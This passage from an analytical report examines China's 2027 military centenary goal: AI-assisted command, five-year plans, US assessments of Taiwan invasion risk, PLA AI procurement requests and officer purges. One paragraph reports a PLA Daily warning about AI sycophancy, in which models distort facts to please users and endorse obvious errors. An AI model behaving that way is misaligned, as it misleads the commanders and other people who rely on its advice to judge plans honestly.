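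Some senior officers want to go further than the standard formula. In August 2026, the Ukrainian site InternetUA relayed a Bloomberg report on two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, called for algorithms that produce optimal plans and AI that automates decisions in real time. In the other, scholars from the same university and the National University of Defense Technology made the more conventional proposal that people and machines make decisions together. Zhu's recommendation is close to the third phase in Takagi's survey, but it does not describe a working system.

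According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Voice of America, the leaders of China and the United States agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks recorded the agreement.

Unreliable data may delay the use of AI in command more than principle does. An AI that helps a commander plan an operation needs accurate data on how many units are ready to fight, and it depends on honest reports from those units. Lim argues that officers frightened by Xi's purges have reason to exaggerate, and that their false reports will end up in the AI's data. *PLA Daily* used the phrase "data fabrication" six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, but Lim found no article that connects political pressure on officers with bad data for military AI. The lack of such articles proves little, because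 no editor at that newspaper could safely print the connection. Targeting and undersea tracking are much less exposed to this problem because they rely mainly on sensors. If this argument is right, the PLA should get dependable AI for finding targets well before it gets it for planning campaigns.

A model that tends to agree with its users can give bad advice even when it works from an honest report. Liu's 2026 *South China Morning Post* story, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, describes a *PLA Daily* warning about models that distort facts to suit their users and even endorse obvious errors. This affects the first phase of AI command, in which the machine only gives advice. A commander who asks for a second opinion on a bad plan might find that the model just agrees with him.

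### What the official plans schedule

Official statements focus much more on networks than on machine commanders. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to run them. According to Xinhua (2024), Zhang Youxia, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission and since removed, said the reform met "the most pressing need", which was to reshape the network information system to better support joint operations. Earlier reforms had enabled information to circulate efficiently among units within each theatre command, the regional headquarters that direct the different services together, according to the same report. But Zhang's choice of words suggests that the networks were still a serious weakness. Informatization was the urgent task almost four years after Xu had made it the "lead", and AI command would have to run on the networks it produced.

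The October 2025 plenum then approved the proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The military part, in CSET's translation, calls for the PLA to achieve its centenary objectives "on schedule" and repeats the formula on integrated development. It also calls for faster work on "unmanned intelligent combat forces" and on ways to counter an enemy's. The PLA is to coordinate its network information systems, make more use of data and "build an intelligentized military system", which, unlike the centenary objectives, has no target date.

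The finished plan, released in March 2026, keeps this arrangement. EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, calls for the PLA to "fast-track" unmanned, intelligent forces while it upgrades conventional ones. It then lists work on networks and data, "so as to develop an intelligent military system". This wording presents the intelligent system as the result of the other work, and the plan runs for more than three years after the anniversary. It gives no number of drones or AI-equipped units for 2027 or 2030.

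In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, published in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, Tang compares the new plan with earlier ones. Unmanned and intelligent warfare, data resources and the intelligentized military system all appear for the first time in a five-year plan under Xi. AI has therefore become more prominent since the 14th plan, which called for integrated development without these specific tasks. Tang also reads the repetition of old goals as a sign that earlier efforts disappointed the leadership. If so, the repeated call for "integrated development" would mean that integration has gone slowly. This is possible, but Chinese plans also repeat goals that are on track. The new regulations that accompanied the plan are better evidence for Tang's reading. One of them, in force since 1 March 2026, governs military theory, with annual plans and standards for judging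 how much a theory contributes to combat effectiveness. Theorists may find it harder to publish forecasts that have no practical use.

At the Politburo session of 30 July 2026, Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office lectured the leaders on modernization. Xi called that day for building the intelligent military system "gradually", separately from his instruction on the 2027 goals. Xinhua reported that he tied this call to wider use of unmanned intelligent technologies and to work on the network information system. He also called for rigorous testing under combat conditions and better supervision of major projects.

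The word "gradually" in a news summary is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with both planning documents, which name the intelligent military system without a deadline. The Party probably expects the PLA to make faster progress on AI and have some usable unmanned forces by August 2027, and to complete the full system later. Integrated development is still the first element of the 2027 goal, so any assessment of the goal has to include AI. But "speeding up" sets no threshold, and the PLA could claim to have done it with almost any amount of AI in service. The leadership is therefore as free to declare success as it was with mechanization in 2020.

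Foreign wars have made the tone more urgent, but they have not led writers to add a date. In *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, Liu reports on an April 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary that called AI-driven warfare a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate the technology faster. The commentator thought the American and Israeli campaign against Iran was the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations. If so, the "coming era" that Wu foresaw in 2020 had begun in other countries' wars, though not in China.

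No firmer timetable appeared in the autumn of 2026. The CCP Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October to discuss Party discipline, and its communiqué lists stronger military modernization among the Politburo's recent work. On 1 October a contributor to *PLA Daily* wrote that intelligentized war was only showing its first signs and that a technical advantage would not turn into fighting ability by itself. The writer was thinking of muskets and tanks, which changed war only after armies had changed their organization, tactics and command to suit them. On 17 November another contributor wrote that intelligent technology was already deeply embedded in every area of military development. Both can be right, since an army can put AI into many of its offices and weapons before it knows how to fight a war with them.

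## What outside analysts think must be ready by 2027

The Party has published no targets for the PLA's centenary, so outsiders have had to infer what the PLA must be able to do by then. Most have focused on Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory. Some observers treat 2027 as the year by which China will attack. Others think the PLA must be able to win a war over Taiwan by then, whether or not Xi decides to start one. More cautious analysts see 2027 as a modernization milestone on the way to 2035, with no special connection to an invasion. Press reports often conflate these views, even though China's leaders can order the PLA to be ready for a war without having decided to fight it.

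### How 2027 became a date for war

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then led US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told Congress that the threat from China could materialize "in the next six years". Davidson did not name 2027, as the Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* points out, but his six-year period ended that year, which was also the PLA's new deadline. The period became known in Washington as the "Davidson Window", according to Fox News' *US intel finds no China plan invade Taiwan 2027 despite military buildup*. Davidson's testimony is poor evidence of what the centenary goal requires, because he was estimating a threat rather than interpreting a Chinese document.

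In February 2023, William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to do so. If the intelligence was right, it strongly supports the view that 2027 is a deadline for being able to invade, though many people took it as a date for the invasion itself.

US intelligence agencies concluded in their Annual Threat Assessment of 18 March 2026 that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The agencies also described the PLA's progress on the forces it could use against Taiwan as "steady but uneven". According to the assessment, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), Chinese officials recognize that a landing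 would carry "a high risk of failure".

The public version gave little of the reasoning behind these judgements and came out while President Trump was taking a more conciliatory line towards Beijing. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understate China's Taiwan strategy. That may be true, and the word "currently" leaves room for a change of plan. But the claim that Xi has chosen an attack date requires evidence, which neither Davidson nor Burns provided.

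The Pentagon had written that China expected to be able to take Taiwan by force as early as 2027, which is compatible with having no plan to do so. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) describes this as a projection that Beijing wanted to take the island by force as early as that year, and so presents the newer US assessment as an apparent retreat.

### The Pentagon's three capabilities

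The most detailed official American account of the 2027 goal is in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the latest annual report to Congress on the Chinese military. The Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, released it on 23 December 2025. According to the Department, the Central Military Commission set the goal internally in late 2019, almost a year before the Fifth Plenum made it public. The Department quotes integrated development as the goal's published content, but also says the PLA has tied success to "three major strategic capabilities".

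| Capability | What the Department thinks it requires |
|---|---|
| Strategic decisive victory (战略决胜) | The PLA can credibly win a war over Taiwan at an acceptable cost, probably even if the United States joins in |
| Strategic counterbalance (战略制衡) | China has enough nuclear and other strategic power to deter or restrain American intervention |
| Strategic deterrence and control (战略慑控) | The PLA has enough forces to keep the war from spreading and to discourage other countries from taking advantage of it |

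The Department infers from these capabilities that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, five months after the anniversary. It states this inference more firmly than the supporting passage, where every definition contains the word "likely". The Department gives the Chinese names of the capabilities but does not identify the PLA text that links them to 2027, so readers cannot check how authoritative the link is. It also acknowledges that China has not revealed significant requirements of the goal.

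An expectation is not a forecast of success, either. Elsewhere in the same report the Department judges that, as of 2024, Chinese leaders remained unsure whether the PLA could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States. It describes four ways in which they might try to force unification:

- Limited military, cyber and economic pressure would cost the least, but it would work only if Taiwan's will to resist gave way.
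- Missile and air strikes could damage air bases, radars and the island's leadership. The PLA would probably struggle to coordinate the services and to assess the damage quickly enough to decide what to hit again.
- A blockade could cut off vital imports for weeks or months, combined with missile strikes and the seizure of outlying islands.
- An amphibious landing would be the most decisive option and also one of the hardest operations the PLA could attempt. It would need control of the air and sea, and then a rapid build-up of troops on the beachhead.

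The definitions of the three required capabilities do not mention AI. The Department's clearest figures are for nuclear warheads and strike range. China had just over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and was on course for more than 1,000 by 2030, and its conventional strikes would probably be effective 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. A PLA with enough missiles, ships and warheads might satisfy all three definitions with very little AI.

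In the Department's account, AI would help the PLA win faster by supporting its core operational concept, which the Department calls multi-domain precision warfare. A network of sensors and command posts would gather information from every domain, AI would help analyse it, and commanders would use the results to find and strike weak points in the American military system.

According to the Department, the PLA was still developing its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare in 2024 and was experimenting with different uses of AI. Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but China was behind the West in the most advanced AI chips and relied partly on stockpiles and on shell companies that evaded export controls. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has described a plan by Chinese companies to bring 70 percent of the semiconductor supply chain they need under domestic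 control by 2028, which is after the anniversary.

The evidence is also getting old. Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College notes in *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) that much of it stops in late 2024 or early 2025, although the list of purged officers runs to May 2025. The Pentagon therefore described the PLA as it was more than two years before the deadline. If the 2026 edition follows the same schedule, it will appear in late December.

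### A milestone with Taiwan in view

Chinese publications seldom connect the goal to Taiwan as directly as the Pentagon does. The Jamestown Foundation finds that the Party's statements promise a stronger defence of sovereignty and security without tying the military's modernization to Taiwan policy. Chinese academics and officers who discuss a timetable for action over the island are often thinking of dates well after 2027. The Pentagon relies on Chinese media reports, but even these describe a force strong enough to bring Taiwan's leaders to the negotiating table, which might not require an invasion.

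The main exception is a 2023 article by Lieutenant General He Lei, whom the Jamestown Foundation identifies as a vice president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. He Lei argues that the PLA must reach the centenary goal on schedule to carry out four missions: defending China's sovereignty and territory, achieving national unification, protecting overseas interests, and helping keep the peace regionally and globally. He Lei blames "Taiwan independence" forces and their Western supporters for making peaceful unification less likely.

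He Lei's article makes it hard to argue that the goal has nothing to do with Taiwan. But it sets no date for using force, and unification is only one of the four missions. The article is by a senior military academic and, like the forecasts of AI command in *PLA Daily*, is not an order. It supports the view that the PLA wants to be more capable of fighting over Taiwan by 2027, but it doesn't show that anyone has defined how capable.

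Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation doubts that the PLA is mainly preparing for such a war. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Heath thinks the PLA's modernization still serves above all to keep the Party in power, and sees inefficient institutions and untested forces as major obstacles to a large operation. Heath reads the 2027 goal as an attempt to speed up reforms for informatized and intelligentized warfare. This reading is closer to the goal's published wording than the Pentagon's is.

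Heath's doubts about the PLA's readiness are more convincing than the claim about its purpose. The PLA has not fought a war for decades, and the Pentagon also has doubts about its coordination. But in 2024 the PLA twice held large exercises around Taiwan that simulated a blockade, which suggests it is preparing for war. An army can protect the Party at home while preparing to fight abroad, often with the same officers.

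Hart and colleagues, who showed that the Party never moved its 2035 deadline, also treat 2027 as a milestone. Saxena (2026) does the same in *The Chinese PLA @ 99*, a commentary for India's Takshashila Institution, and describes the goal as an effort to close capability gaps on the way to a world-class military. Saxena thinks an invasion is operationally possible "tomorrow" but considers China's sustained military build-up the larger danger. Saxena is also one of the few outside analysts to list slow intelligentization among the main obstacles to the 2027 goal, alongside corruption and a failure to put quality before quantity.

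Erickson calls 2027 a "waypoint to a waypoint", because the PLA must still complete its desired force structure by 2035 and seeks unmatched capabilities by mid-century. But Erickson also accepts the Pentagon's view that the PLA is working towards a specific ability to fight over Taiwan. This combined view fits the evidence best, since the Party's documents establish 2027 as a milestone, and Burns, the Pentagon and He Lei give good reason to think that Taiwan is the main test of progress.

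### What the PLA has tried to buy

American interest in the PLA's AI predates the centenary goal. Elsa Kania, an American specialist in Chinese military technology, had testified on the subject to a congressional commission by 2019. The Western debate at that time was largely about whether AI might let the PLA leap ahead of the US military. Much of the evidence came from Chinese plans and theory articles, which show the PLA's ambitions better than its purchases.

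Procurement records come a step closer. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, used more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. A request for proposals describes something the buyer wants and invites companies to bid. The CSET team picked out the AI-related ones with keywords and a language model, had a model translate them, and then read a large subset by hand. For this study they concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The PLA wanted, among other things:

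- a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles;
- software to forecast unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data;
- AI to recognize submarines from sonar data and to combine reports from different sensors into a track of a ship;
- algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, which could help with targeting it;
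- a library of fake video, audio and images, built from material in at least ten languages;
- surveillance equipment for its bases, including one system able to store five million faces.

Probasco and colleagues saw a persistent effort to counter American strengths at sea and in space, which fits the Pentagon's account of a force preparing for American intervention over Taiwan. Some requests also match weaknesses the Pentagon describes. For example, the PLA asked for an airborne platform to assess damage and for algorithms that measure structural damage in drone images. These might help a commander learn sooner whether a missile had destroyed its target, but they would not settle which service should fire the next one.

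Much of the list is informatization. The PLA asked for data storage, links between aircraft and ships, and tools to maintain and protect its networks, and many of the network requests did not mention a specific AI technique. Integrated development should lead to this kind of procurement, in which the PLA buys the data and connections alongside the software that will use them.

A request shows only that someone in the PLA wanted a system and was prepared to pay for it. If the navy advertises for software that lets a patrol boat recognize submarines by their sound, a company still has to win the contract and make the software work. The navy then has to test it in noisy water, install it on other boats, train the crews and update it when opponents change their submarines. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell which requests led to workable systems or how well any of them perform.

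Most of the budgets were small and contractors often had just three to six months to deliver, which suggests that many of the projects were trials. The team found no requests for major weapons systems and left most of the material on robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, so the study covers little of the unmanned force that Chinese planners now emphasize. It also lacks secret purchases, which would make the PLA look less active than it is. The broad definition of "AI-related" has the opposite effect, because it includes data collection and some "algorithms" that may be ordinary orbital mechanics.

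The short schedules matter for 2027 because a six-month project that began at the end of 2024 should have finished by about the middle of 2025, leaving two years to put a successful prototype into service. At least one of the thousands of requests will very likely have produced something useful by the anniversary. Analysts cannot tell from procurement notices how many requests succeed or whether the results change the way whole units fight.

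### The purges

Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA is interested in AI advice for commanders partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. Xi has also been removing those officers in large numbers. By the Department of War's count, the Party had removed or begun investigating eight of the 42 military members it chose for the Central Committee in 2022. The investigations reached every service and theatre command, and at least 26 current or former managers of state arms companies.

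Corruption has damaged both careers and equipment. The Department cites faulty lids on missile silos and, as a possible case, a new submarine that sank beside its pier. In March 2024 He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained about poor equipment and false reports to the leadership. He disappeared from public view a year later. Lim fears that such false reports will mislead the PLA's planning AI.

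The Pentagon expects the anti-corruption purges to disrupt the PLA in the short term, but thinks the PLA could become more proficient if it uses them to remove the causes of corruption. The Pentagon says it cannot tell how much the purges have slowed work towards 2027. Erickson broadly agrees and warns against treating the turmoil as lasting weakness, but adds that some improvements might come only after the 2027 centenary.

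Silo lids are the strongest support for this optimism, because engineers can repair a defect once inspectors have found it. The Department's 2024 report concluded that the rocket force had probably repaired its lids. But the Department also thinks earlier anti-corruption campaigns failed, probably because the Party has been unable or unwilling to change the practices that allow corruption or to give independent investigators real power. Unless that changes, Xi may keep replacing officers without making the military less corrupt.

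The Jamestown Foundation notes that the military chapter of the 14th Five-Year Plan did not mention corruption, but that by 2024 official Chinese media were calling the fight against it essential to the centenary goal. The Party can therefore count dismissals for corruption as progress towards 2027, while foreign analysts count them as disruption.

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. Only one of the six officers who joined Xi on the commission in 2022 was still in good standing. The Pentagon's report came out a month before the announcement and Erickson's article two weeks before, so neither takes the investigations into account.

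The removal of Zhang and Liu weakens the optimistic view in two ways. First, *PLA Daily* accused them of undermining the authority of the commission's chairman, Xi, and removing officers for political reasons does not in itself improve silos or submarines. Second, Liu's department planned joint operations, where the Pentagon already thought the PLA was weak. Whoever took over that work had about eighteen months left before the anniversary.
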